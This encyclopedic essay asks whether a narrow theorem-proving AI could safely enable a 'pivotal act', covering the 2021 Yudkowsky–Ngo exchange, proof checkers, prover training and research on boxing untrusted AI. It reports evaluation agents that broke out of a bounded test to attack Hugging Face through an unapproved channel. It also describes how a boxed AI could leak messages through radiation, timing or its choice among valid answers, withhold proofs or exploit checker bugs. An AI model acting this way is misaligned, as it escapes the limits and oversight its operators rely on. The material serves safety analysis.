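# Pivotal acts by narrow AI systems, and whether people must understand what such systems produce

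## The question: could an AI that only proves theorems prevent a catastrophe?

In the debate on risks from advanced AI, a pivotal act is an action with a large and lasting good effect on the world's future. The term usually refers to an act after which nobody can cause a catastrophe with AI, by accident or on purpose. Most of the proposed acts require an AI system so capable that it would itself be dangerous. Some researchers have therefore looked at narrow systems, which developers build or train for one kind of task. If a narrow system could make a pivotal act possible, people might get this protection without first building such a dangerous system.

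Theorem proving is the main test case. A simple program can check a mathematical proof, so people can accept the proof without trusting the system that found it, and perhaps without understanding the proof. It is much less clear that correct theorems would prevent a catastrophe.

### What counts as pivotal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the term "pivotal act" on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that he helped set up in the 2010s. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. "Pivotal" originally covered disasters too, but researchers kept finding that they had no precise word for decisive beneficial events alone. By late 2021 they used it only for good events that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically raise the chance of such an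 outcome.

The billion-year timescale is meant to keep the definition strict. Someone whose project turns out to matter less than they hoped will be tempted to argue that it still helps indirectly, usually by contributing to something with many other inputs (better mathematics helps research, and research helps safety). Arbital rules out such arguments with an analogy in which someone deals cards from a deck until an ace turns up. Most cards are ordinary AI systems. The few aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for disastrous ones. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

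By this standard, curing cancer is not pivotal, and neither is proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which Arbital lists by name. Using a limited AI to copy fifty human researchers into computers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed would count, because they could do decades or centuries of unhurried work on AI safety while everyone else was still rushing. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

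In a written conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky explained why he thought something so drastic would be needed. Suppose someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work, and it becomes possible to scale it to dangerously superhuman levels. In the best case, he expected, only a very few actors would have it for the next three months to two years, and they could agree to hold back. After that, too many people would have code that would destroy the world if any one of them scaled it up far enough. Somebody would therefore have to remove the danger before then. He saw no way for humans to do this unaided, so he concluded that the first builders would have to use the AGI itself.

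His usual example was building self-replicating nanoscale machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. He offered this as a gauge of how much power an act would need, not as a plan. He said he had another act in mind that would be easier to do safely, but that it was also far outside the range of politically acceptable ideas.

Ngo did not accept all of this. He described his intuitions about pivotal acts as not very specific, and said he was quite uncertain about the geopolitics and about how long the world would have between roughly human-level AI and AI that threatens everyone. If that interval lasts for decades, or if governments manage to control the hardware, many modest measures might together achieve what one drastic act was supposed to do. The question about theorem provers matters either way, since a safe system with very large good effects would be welcome however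 long the interval is.

### Provers, proofs and checkers

An older idea for safe AI is the oracle, a system whose only job is to answer questions. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents the idea as a dialogue. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, because it sounds so much safer than the alternatives. Bob objects that it is only as safe as its builders' ability to give an AI the stable goal of doing nothing except answering, and that this goal is hard to write down exactly. The dialogue ends at a far more restricted device. People choose certain theorems in advance, the AI may output only proofs of them, a machine checks each proof, and then the machine throws the proof away. People learn that the theorem is provable and nothing more. ("Zermelo-Fraenkel" refers to the standard axioms of set theory, on which most of mathematics can rest.)

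The AI system that searches for proofs in such an arrangement is called the prover, and it must produce a formal proof. Mathematicians ordinarily write for trained readers and leave out steps that those readers can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and the checking goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). A person could in principle check one by hand, but there are so many steps that people leave it to software.

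A small example is the fact that two even numbers always add up to an even number, which The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* uses to show what a proof adds to a list of examples. Trying a few pairs reveals the pattern, while a proof covers every pair at once. Call an integer *n* even if there is an integer *k* with *n* = 2*k*. The statement is that if *a* and *b* are even, then *a* + *b* is even. Here is a proof with the reason for each line:

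1. *a* = 2*k* for some integer *k* (because *a* is even)
2. *b* = 2*m* for some integer *m* (because *b* is even)
3. *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* (from lines 1 and 2, by substitution)
4. 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*) (distributive law)
5. *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*) (from lines 3 and 4)
6. *k* + *m* is an integer (the sum of two integers is an integer)
7. *a* + *b* is even (from lines 5 and 6, by the definition)

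The checker is a program that compares each of these lines with the rule it cites. If somebody changes 2(*k* + *m*) in line 4 to 2*km*, the check fails at that line. The result doesn't depend on what even numbers are useful for, or on whether a mathematician or an untrustworthy AI wrote the proof. In Lean, the proof language most popular among mathematicians, a small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. Finding a proof can take centuries, but once somebody has written it out in full, checking it is routine, even if it runs to millions of lines. A weak, simple program can therefore check the work of a very powerful prover, which is the main appeal of the idea.

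### The exchange of September 2021

Ngo's first suggestion for a pivotal act was for AI systems to make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would require some of the most dangerous abilities, such as writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone.

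It did not. Yudkowsky replied that if a pivotal act needed only an AI that proved theorems, without having to explain them to humans, it would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue". He attached two reservations. Humanity would still not be out of danger, and he did not know how to build even that AI without killing everybody. (These were chat messages, and Yudkowsky later asked readers to report them as replies to particular questions and not as his main thesis.)

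The condition about explaining matters a good deal because a prover that had to persuade a human reader would have a reason to model that reader, and modelling people was one of the things Yudkowsky most wanted to avoid. Later in the same conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why "solving scientific problems" might be more dangerous than proving theorems. Ngo guessed that it was because people have to read and judge a scientific result, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor and added two more. An AI scientist has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it, and it often has to design experiments, which means searching for actions that will have particular effects. A prover that works on pure mathematics and reports to a machine checker seems to need none of this.

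Before the two men turned to science, Yudkowsky had already described the kind of case that would satisfy him. In it, aliens promise to hand over a safe superintelligence as soon as humanity gives them a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture. He said that world would have a plausible though not certain path to safety.

The conjecture concerns sums *a* + *b* = *c* of positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let *d* be the product of the distinct primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Usually *d* is much larger than *c*. For example, in 4 + 11 = 15 the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so *d* is 330. But in 3 + 125 = 128 the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *d* is just 30. The conjecture says, roughly, that big exceptions are rare. Formally, for every ε > 0, only finitely many such sums have *c* > *d*<sup>1+ε</sup> (O'Neil 2012, *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*).

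Yudkowsky chose it as a theorem only mildly out of human reach. He thought it might be proved by what he called a shallow mind, which would practise mathematics by itself, memorise an enormous number of fairly simple proof patterns, and search deeply through combinations of them. It might never grasp mathematics as abstractly as people do. He was not sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out. Ngo had in mind a stronger system that understands mathematics more deeply than any human but perhaps understands little else. The two men disagreed most about whether such skill would stay confined to mathematics.

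The ABC conjecture also suits the story because mathematicians disagree about whether it has been proven. Shinichi Mochizuki claimed a proof in 2012, which explains Yudkowsky's aside "if you think it hasn't already been proven". Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix believed they had found a flaw in the proof, and according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* most specialists still regard the conjecture as open. O'Neil argued in 2012 that an argument isn't a proof until its author has convinced other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. The aliens in Yudkowsky's story, however, only want a file that passes a check, so nobody on Earth has to follow the argument in it.

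But the aliens also choose the statement and turn its proof into a saved world. Without them, someone has to name a real theorem whose proof would have a comparable effect. Yudkowsky said that every task he could think of that would actually save the world looked much more problematic than theorem proving. He made the same point when Ngo suggested other ways of weakening an AI, such as giving it a short memory, replying that if a rock could save the world, "I can build you a very safe rock". Arbital's discussion of the Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle likewise says there is no obvious way to save the world by learning that pre-chosen theorems are provable, and adds that MIRI would make the oracle a high priority if a reader thought of one. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a follow-up post, collected Yudkowsky's remarks under the question "Should we pivot there?" and sketched a plan for such an act.

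### From prover to use

In 2021 a prover of this strength was hypothetical. By 2026 AI systems were writing longer formal proofs than any human team could. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people around 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, that its AI had produced in 11 days. The AI was translating a proof mathematicians already had, but on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved an open problem, the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts that proof at roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for any human to check.

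This is about as close as reality has come to the alien story, and it helps show how a prover could affect the world. People write down exactly what they want proved (the specification). The prover searches for a proof, which leaves the machine through some channel, and a checker accepts or rejects it. People may or may not study the proof afterwards and come to understand it. Finally, somebody uses the result. This process can end in a pivotal act only if the prover is safe, the check is sound, the specification is the right one, and the result changes what happens in the world.

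A safe prover does no harm while searching for proofs and outputs nothing harmful alongside them. The Riemann case gives little reassurance about either condition, because Claude is a general-purpose model, unlike the shallow specialist Yudkowsky imagined, and Alpöge steered its work. The case shows that AI can help produce a machine-readable proof of a very hard theorem, but leaves open whether a narrow system could have done so.

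Hindustan Times reports that the proof checker Lean has had bugs, like any other software, and that programmers have written its kernel in several languages so that one version can catch another's mistakes. The non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after the announcement. Proofs from an untrusted prover need a stricter check than those from an honest mathematician, because a powerful search for anything the checker will accept may find a bug in the checker instead of a proof.

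Even a perfect proof checker cannot verify that people asked for the right thing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file, but not that this claim is the Riemann hypothesis. A small mistake in a definition can make a theorem worthless. If somebody types "rational number" for "integer" in the definition of even, every integer counts as even, since 7 is twice 3.5, and the checker will still accept a proof that even numbers add up to even numbers. This danger was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the Lean community's shared library already contained a statement of the problem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the new theorem matched it. Nobody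 has a comparable statement for "this machine will not hurt anyone".

So with a checker, people don't have to understand the proof, but they still have to understand the statement and see what would follow if it were true. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician quoted by International Business Times, observed that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof. It was certified anyway.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis does not have the effect on the world that a pivotal act needs. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* states that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. The proof matters a great deal to number theory because it confirms a large body of mathematics that had assumed the hypothesis, but it does nothing to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Arbital's list had classed such a proof as not pivotal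 before anyone had one.

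## Does skill at proving theorems stay narrow?

A theorem prover offers a safe route to a pivotal act only if an AI can become far better than people at proving theorems without also gaining dangerous abilities, such as planning in the physical world or manipulating people. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2021 about how likely that is, with little evidence to go on. Since then, machines have gone from struggling with school competition problems to helping prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Researchers have also begun to measure how training in mathematics affects a model's other abilities.

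### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky began his argument with human brains, which natural selection shaped for tasks like chipping flint handaxes and dealing with other humans. People now use the same brains to prove theorems and design cars, although the brain has no region specialized for car design as it does for vision. He inferred that tasks that look unrelated can require mostly the same thinking, and that someone who doesn't know what theorem proving takes will think it is more separate from other skills than it is.

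Yudkowsky's example was a system that drives red cars. Learning to drive a red car means learning to steer, brake and judge distances, and none of that depends on the paint. Developers therefore can't train a system to drive red cars very well without also giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones, even if it has never encountered a blue car. The example concerns only ability, since Yudkowsky allowed that somebody might build a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. In a 2022 essay on MIRI's website, he claimed more generally that the methods training finds most easily for the problems people want solved carry over readily to problems people would rather leave alone. He concluded that even a safe system, if it were strong enough for a pivotal act, would have the ability to kill everybody, and its design would have to keep it from doing so.

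He thought the shared skill in mathematics was the pursuit of subgoals. To prove a hard theorem, people look for smaller results that would help, and then for still smaller results that would help prove those. People also plan a business or a war by working backwards from an aim to the steps that would achieve it. A system that had learned to do this generally enough might do it for other aims.

Ngo expected that a network trained to prove theorems set by another network could go far beyond human level without having any goals about the outside world. He reasoned that human ancestors had to work all day to survive, in groups where having power over others helped, whereas the network would face neither pressure. Mathematics also seemed to him much closer to pattern recognition than running a company, which takes long-term memory, motivation and sustained, coherent effort. As evidence he cited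 GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 worked by combining huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns, and he doubted that adding more layers would turn such a system into a true AGI.

Ngo also saw a bias in the opposite direction. As long as nobody knows how human abilities work, he said, people will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

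They disagreed less about mathematics than about most other tasks. Yudkowsky thought developers might build his shallow prover in two parts, with a large network to suggest steps and an outer program to direct the search, like AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The outer program might be powerful without reflecting on itself, so the whole system might prove theorems at a superhuman level without being an agent. He added that separating the search in this way does not make AI systems safe in general. He still expected the obvious descendants of current methods to generalise to taking over the world once they became superhuman enough at almost anything, but with theorem proving this would plausibly happen later and at a higher level of skill.

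In a later conversation, Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", though he expected it to need some new techniques. He and Yudkowsky both thought mathematics was shallower than science. Yudkowsky was less sure that it was as shallow as Go, and noted that machines had surpassed people at Go but not at mathematics. He also conceded that such guesses had often been wrong, since many people had expected Go to need deep thought and self-driving cars to be easy.

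The two men did roughly agree that a shallow system can be recognised by its failure on examples slightly outside its training data. It might know 27 × 18, for instance, but be unable to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. Yudkowsky remarked that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown that those two abilities are awkwardly close.

### How a prover learns

The first provers based on language models predate this exchange. *LAMP* (2026) traces the approach to GPT-f, a language model trained further on formal proofs. GPT-f suggested single proof steps, and a search program tried the most promising ones first. HyperTree Proof Search then added AlphaZero-style training, in which the system keeps learning from the proofs it finds.

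The statement that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n* shows how such a system works. At the start there is one goal, the statement itself. The language model suggests several possible next steps, for instance treating even and odd *n* separately, or rewriting the expression as *n*(*n* + 1). Lean tries each step, rejects any that breaks the rules, and returns whatever remains to be proved. Splitting into cases leaves two goals:

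- If *n* = 2*k*, then *n*² + *n* = 2(2*k*² + *k*), which is even.
- If *n* = 2*k* + 1, then *n*² + *n* = 2(2*k* + 1)(*k* + 1), which is even.

Once both goals are gone, the proof is complete. On a hard problem most suggestions fail, so the search program keeps a tree of half-finished proofs and works on the most promising branches. When a branch succeeds, training makes the steps along it more likely in future. No person has to judge any of this, because the checker supplies the reward.

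AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2024, combines a language model with AlphaZero in this way. People have written little formal mathematics, so the developers first used Gemini, their general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) adds that the system kept learning during the competition by proving variations of the contest problems until it could prove the originals.

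AlphaProof's design is close to the one Yudkowsky had described three years earlier, in which a network suggests steps and a separate search directs them. An important difference is that AlphaProof's network, unlike the shallow mind he described, went through general pre-training before it began to practise proofs, and Gemini supplied many of its exercises.

More recent provers divide the work less sharply between the network and an outer program. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning in an environment that combines Lean with other tools. The model learns how to use the tools and how to proceed from one attempt to the next. The network therefore does part of the job that AlphaProof gave to an outer program, which makes it harder for people to see what the system is doing.

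*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) also provides some direct evidence about subgoals. It examined Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter prover, at the points in its proofs where one step creates exactly two subtasks. In the proofs the prover had learned from, the two subtasks were about equally large 51% of the time. After reinforcement learning, this rose to 56%, while the share of proofs that left the larger subtask until last fell from 35% to 29%. So training changes how a prover divides up its work, and Yudkowsky was right that machine mathematics would involve subgoals too. But these subgoals are all statements in Lean, and dividing one well may have little to do with planning anything else.

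### Olympiads and research problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems a year for the best school students. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. However, some solutions took up to three days, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours. People translated the problems into formal language beforehand.

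A year later Aristotle, a dedicated prover from the company Harmonic, produced formally verified solutions to five of the six problems, enough for gold. People again wrote the formal version of each problem. When a problem asked for an unknown number, a language model with programming tools proposed candidates, and Aristotle then proved the answer. General language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also scored gold that summer, writing their proofs in ordinary English for people to mark. According to *Aristotle* (2025), none of the systems that reached gold solved the sixth problem.

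So by 2025 the specialists solved no more problems than general models, but they had the advantage that a machine had checked every line of their proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that in the Putnam competition for university students later in 2025, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in Lean, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. It also credits AxiomProver with solving and formalising open research conjectures.

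FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, goes well beyond competitions. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose answers a program can check. According to QbitAI's September 2026 article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose flagship, scored 97.6%. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

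The two percentages come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected edition with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems will have lowered the early scores somewhat, but they can't account for a rise from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them. FrontierMath also requires only answers, and a model may find the right answer without being able to prove it.

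The AI systems that are best at mathematics are therefore not narrow. Astra is a general model, and so is Claude, which helped with the Riemann proof. Ngo was right that machines could master mathematics soon, perhaps sooner than either man expected, but it doesn't follow that they did it shallowly. Developers reached this level by building systems that can also program, write and use computers, so we can't tell from the record whether a system without those abilities would have got as far.

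General models could still be ahead only because companies spend more on them. Companies earn far more from a general assistant than from a prover, and they put most of their money and computing power into general models. A specialist prover might do better with the same investment. But developers of specialist provers also choose to start from language models, which they presumably would not do if general pre-training were useless for mathematics.

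### What mathematical training does to other abilities

Training a model only on mathematics should improve its other abilities if mathematical skill depends on a general way of thinking, and should leave them unchanged or weaker if the skill is narrow. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this on more than 20 published models and then ran a controlled experiment.

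Researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated worked solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The copy trained by reinforcement learning rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a programming test and from 42.6% to 57.7% on difficult science questions, although it had practised neither. Outside reasoning tasks, the two copies trained by imitation did much worse than the reinforcement-trained copy. On a test of following instructions, they fell from the original model's 69.2% to about 42%, while the reinforcement-trained copy scored 70.0%.

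Huan and colleagues summarised such results in a transferability index. For each test they calculated the relative gain from training, (score after − score before) / score before. They averaged these gains over a group of tests, divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, and multiplied by 100. The copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 79.6 on other kinds of reasoning, so its relative gain there was about four fifths of its gain in mathematics.

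That figure overstates the carry-over. More than four fifths of the gain comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the original model scored 10.7% and the reinforced copy 65.4%. In a later experiment, the same original model scored 54.3% on ACPBench, so most of the jump probably reflects how the earlier test handled that model's answers. The gains in programming and science don't have this problem, but they are much smaller than the gains on mathematics competitions.

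In the later experiment, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from the collection that Huan's group had assembled. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
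| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

The same training made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, while Gemma became worse at planning and better at using tools, perhaps partly because Gemma had already been trained as an assistant and Qwen was a base model. Both models became worse at refusing harmful requests, though Gemma only slightly. This is evidence against the idea that practising mathematics is harmless.

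Cheng and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that a model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Reinforcement makes it favour strategies that worked in training. For a new problem, let *M* be the set of strategies that would work and *S* the set that training has come to favour on problems like it. Under some simplifying assumptions, the chance that the trained model picks a strategy that works is

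P(*S* ∩ *M*) / P(*S*),

where P gives the probabilities from before training. Suppose a model used to choose strategies A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, and only B works on the new problem. Its chance of success was 30%. If mathematics has taught it to favour B and C, the chance doubles to 30/50, or 60%. If mathematics has taught it to favour A and C, the chance falls to zero.

On this account, training on mathematics mostly changes how often a model uses ways of thinking it already had. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that the original model could never have used these strategies.

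Several smaller experiments fit this account. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of four subjects separately. Each subject, even puzzles, raised the model's mathematics score by about 20 percentage points, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless it had practised logic or puzzles. It seems the model already had the mathematical ability and almost any practice brought it out. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that small models trained on mathematics kept their general reasoning and programming scores or improved them slightly. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) describes the gains outside mathematics as limited.

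Most of this work rewarded models for correct final answers, whereas a formal prover is rewarded when a strict checker accepts its proof. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) comes closer to that case. It describes a model trained to find counterexamples, with a program checking each one. The model improved on four ordinary mathematics benchmarks from which it had seen no examples, but only when it was trained by reinforcement rather than imitation. All four benchmarks test mathematics, though, so the result only shows transfer to very similar tasks.

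Models specialised for writing Lean proofs often get worse at related tasks. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (2025) found that Kimina-Prover, a 7-billion-parameter prover, was worse at ordinary mathematics problems than the general mathematics model it was built from. *Construction-Verification* (2026) reports that specialised provers match or beat general models at standard proofs but fall sharply behind when they have to design an algorithm or restate a problem in another form. They tend to treat every request as a theorem to prove. When *MathAdv* (2026) gave models hints in plain language, two general models proved more theorems, but two specialised provers proved far fewer.

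These provers look shallow by the test that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed, because they fail on examples only slightly outside their training. This favours Ngo's view that skill at formal proof can stay narrow. Unfortunately, the same weaknesses may limit them as mathematicians. *FATE* (2025), a set of tests in advanced algebra, found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was less able than a general model to notice and correct its own mistakes, and suggested that its specialised training might be the cause. If proving the hardest theorems requires that ability, developers will have a reason to restore it.

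A low score also doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. With suitable prompting, Kimina-Prover could still write good solutions in ordinary language. Its specialised training had changed its default behaviour but left much of the earlier skill in place. Anyone relying on a prover's ignorance for safety would need to know that it never had the dangerous knowledge, and poor benchmark results can't establish that.

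### A narrow task given to a general system

Proving a theorem is a narrow task, but when a general model does it, only the instructions are narrow. The model keeps all its other abilities. An incident in July 2026 showed that a narrow task may give little protection.

OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of many AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a bounded test. Some went beyond the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

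Yudkowsky had argued that a powerful system can do harm while solving a problem, whether or not people call the problem intellectual. The July agents fit that description. They had a limited assignment and attacked a company that had nothing to do with it, apparently to complete the assignment.

The agents' behavior doesn't show that a prover trained only on formal mathematics would do the same. The agents were general systems, the test required hacking, and they knew what a company, a network and a scoring program were. A prover that had seen only formal statements and proofs would have no obvious way to learn that Hugging Face exists. But an automatic program would score its work too, so training could reward it for exploiting a bug in the checker, which takes no knowledge of the outside world.

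There is little evidence so far about what a highly skilled prover trained only on formal mathematics would be like. The experiments described here all began with models that had already learned from large amounts of other material, which is hard to avoid because formal mathematics is scarce. AlphaZero learned Go without human examples and surpassed human knowledge of the game after about a day of playing against itself. But every game of Go ends with a winner, while mathematics has no comparable rule for deciding which of its endless true statements are worth proving, so a prover starting from nothing could practise forever on trivial ones. Giving it the theorems that people care about would help, but those include theorems about algorithms and software, because Lean is also a programming language, so even purely formal training would teach it something about computers.

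Yudkowsky thought that a system trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were no more intelligent than a rather dull person, but he was more concerned about one at Einstein's level. A pivotal theorem would presumably require at least Einstein's level. As of late 2026, anyone who wants a machine mathematician that good has to use a general model and make it safe by some means other than narrowness.

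## Limiting what an untrusted prover can tell us

Another way to make a dangerous prover safe is to control what leaves the machine. If nothing it writes ever reaches a person, it can't persuade or deceive anybody. People would still need to get something useful out of it, and several proposals since 2010 would release only facts that mathematics fixes in advance, so that the prover can't influence them.

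### A box that emits one bit

Arbital's dialogue about the Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle reaches its final design after several weaker ones. Alice begins with a question-answering computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link. Bob points out that the AI's computations affect currents inside the machine, which in turn affect the radio waves. Alice puts the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob replies that it can still manipulate the people who read its answers, and that even if nobody tells it about humans, it may deduce a great deal from its own code. So Alice cuts each answer down to a few bits. When Bob objects that the AI could also send signals through the time it takes to reply, she controls the timing as well.

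Alice now wants to ask which of two policies would be better for getting the world out of danger from AI. The answer is one bit, but nobody can check it. Bob expects a hostile AI to pick whichever policy helps a later hostile AI, so even a one-bit answer could do great harm if people acted on it.

Alice's last design therefore allows only answers that a program can check. The box checks proofs of pre-chosen theorems, and its verifier outputs 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. The box then discards the proof, and thermite destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work, but he sees no use for the theorems. When Alice suggests that the AI might also propose theorems, he objects that this would give it many ways to influence how people design later AIs.

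An output of 1 deserves more trust than an output of 0. If the checker has no flaws, a 1 means that a proof exists, whatever the prover was trying to achieve. A 0 could mean that the theorem is false, that it has no proof, that the proof was too hard to find, or that the prover found one and withheld it. So even with this box, a prover that knows a proof can choose whether we see a 1 or a 0.

### Christiano's encrypted box

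In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2010) had already proposed a stronger way to isolate such a machine. Every running computer gives off heat and radiation, and he thought it was hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. His solution was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, if somebody encrypts 3 and 5, a computer without the secret key can add the encrypted numbers and return an encrypted 8. Craig Gentry had recently shown how to do this for arbitrary computations, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for computers to solve.

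Christiano wanted to run the entire AI in this encrypted form. Without the key, nobody can tell an encrypted run of a dangerous program from that of a harmless one. If the AI could affect its surroundings in a way a computer could detect, that effect would distinguish the two runs, and somebody could use it to break the encryption. The box is therefore as strong as the encryption, as long as the AI never gets the key. Christiano warned that a computer handling the key might leak it through radiation.

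In Christiano's main scenario, people ask the boxed AI to write a second AI that is provably friendly to humans. They later destroy the first AI and run a test, also under encryption, on the code it wrote. They then decrypt one bit, which tells them whether the code passed. One reader replied that proving a finished mind friendly when a hostile superintelligence wrote it would take much stronger methods than doing so for an AI built by trusted people. Christiano conceded that such a test is probably incredibly difficult to write. He added that the box would work for any problem with a unique answer that a program can verify.

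The encryption would also require much more computation. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) estimates between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much. At those rates, a proof that normally takes an hour would take between six weeks and 114 years.

### How a correct answer can carry a message

Christiano required a unique answer because an AI that can choose among several correct solutions can influence people through its choice. Simon Fischer took up this difficulty twelve years later in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022). He extends the one-bit box from theorems to a much larger class of problems, then looks for a way to get complete solutions from it.

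The larger class, NP, consists of the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of data with which a program can confirm the answer in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. "Does this theorem have a proof of at most a million symbols?" is in NP if the permitted length counts towards the length of the question, and its certificate is the proof.

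Another example is a puzzle with 1,000 variables, each either 0 or 1, and a list of constraints such as "*x*<sub>1</sub> or *x*<sub>7</sub> must be 1". There are 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations, about 10<sup>301</sup>, so nobody could try them all. But if the prover supplies one that works, a program can check it against the list almost at once. Computer scientists call this problem satisfiability, or SAT. According to a comment under Arbital's dialogue, the theorem box is roughly equivalent to a good SAT solver.

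Suppose 200 of the 1,000 variables can take any value without making the solution incorrect. The prover can then use those 200 to encode 25 characters of ordinary text. Proofs leave much more room for such messages. In December 2010, Christiano warned in a follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis might contain an encoded threat that tricks people into giving the AI more influence.

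Fischer's remedy is to ask for one particular certificate, such as the first in alphabetical order among the shortest. Only one answer satisfies that request, and the question determines it before the prover does anything. People find it by asking yes-or-no questions. For example, suppose exactly two of three binary variables must be 1. The solutions in alphabetical order are 011, 101 and 110, and the questions go as follows.

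| Question | Answer | What people now know |
|---|---|---|
| Does any solution start with 0? | yes | 0 _ _ |
| Does any solution start with 00? | no | 01 _ |
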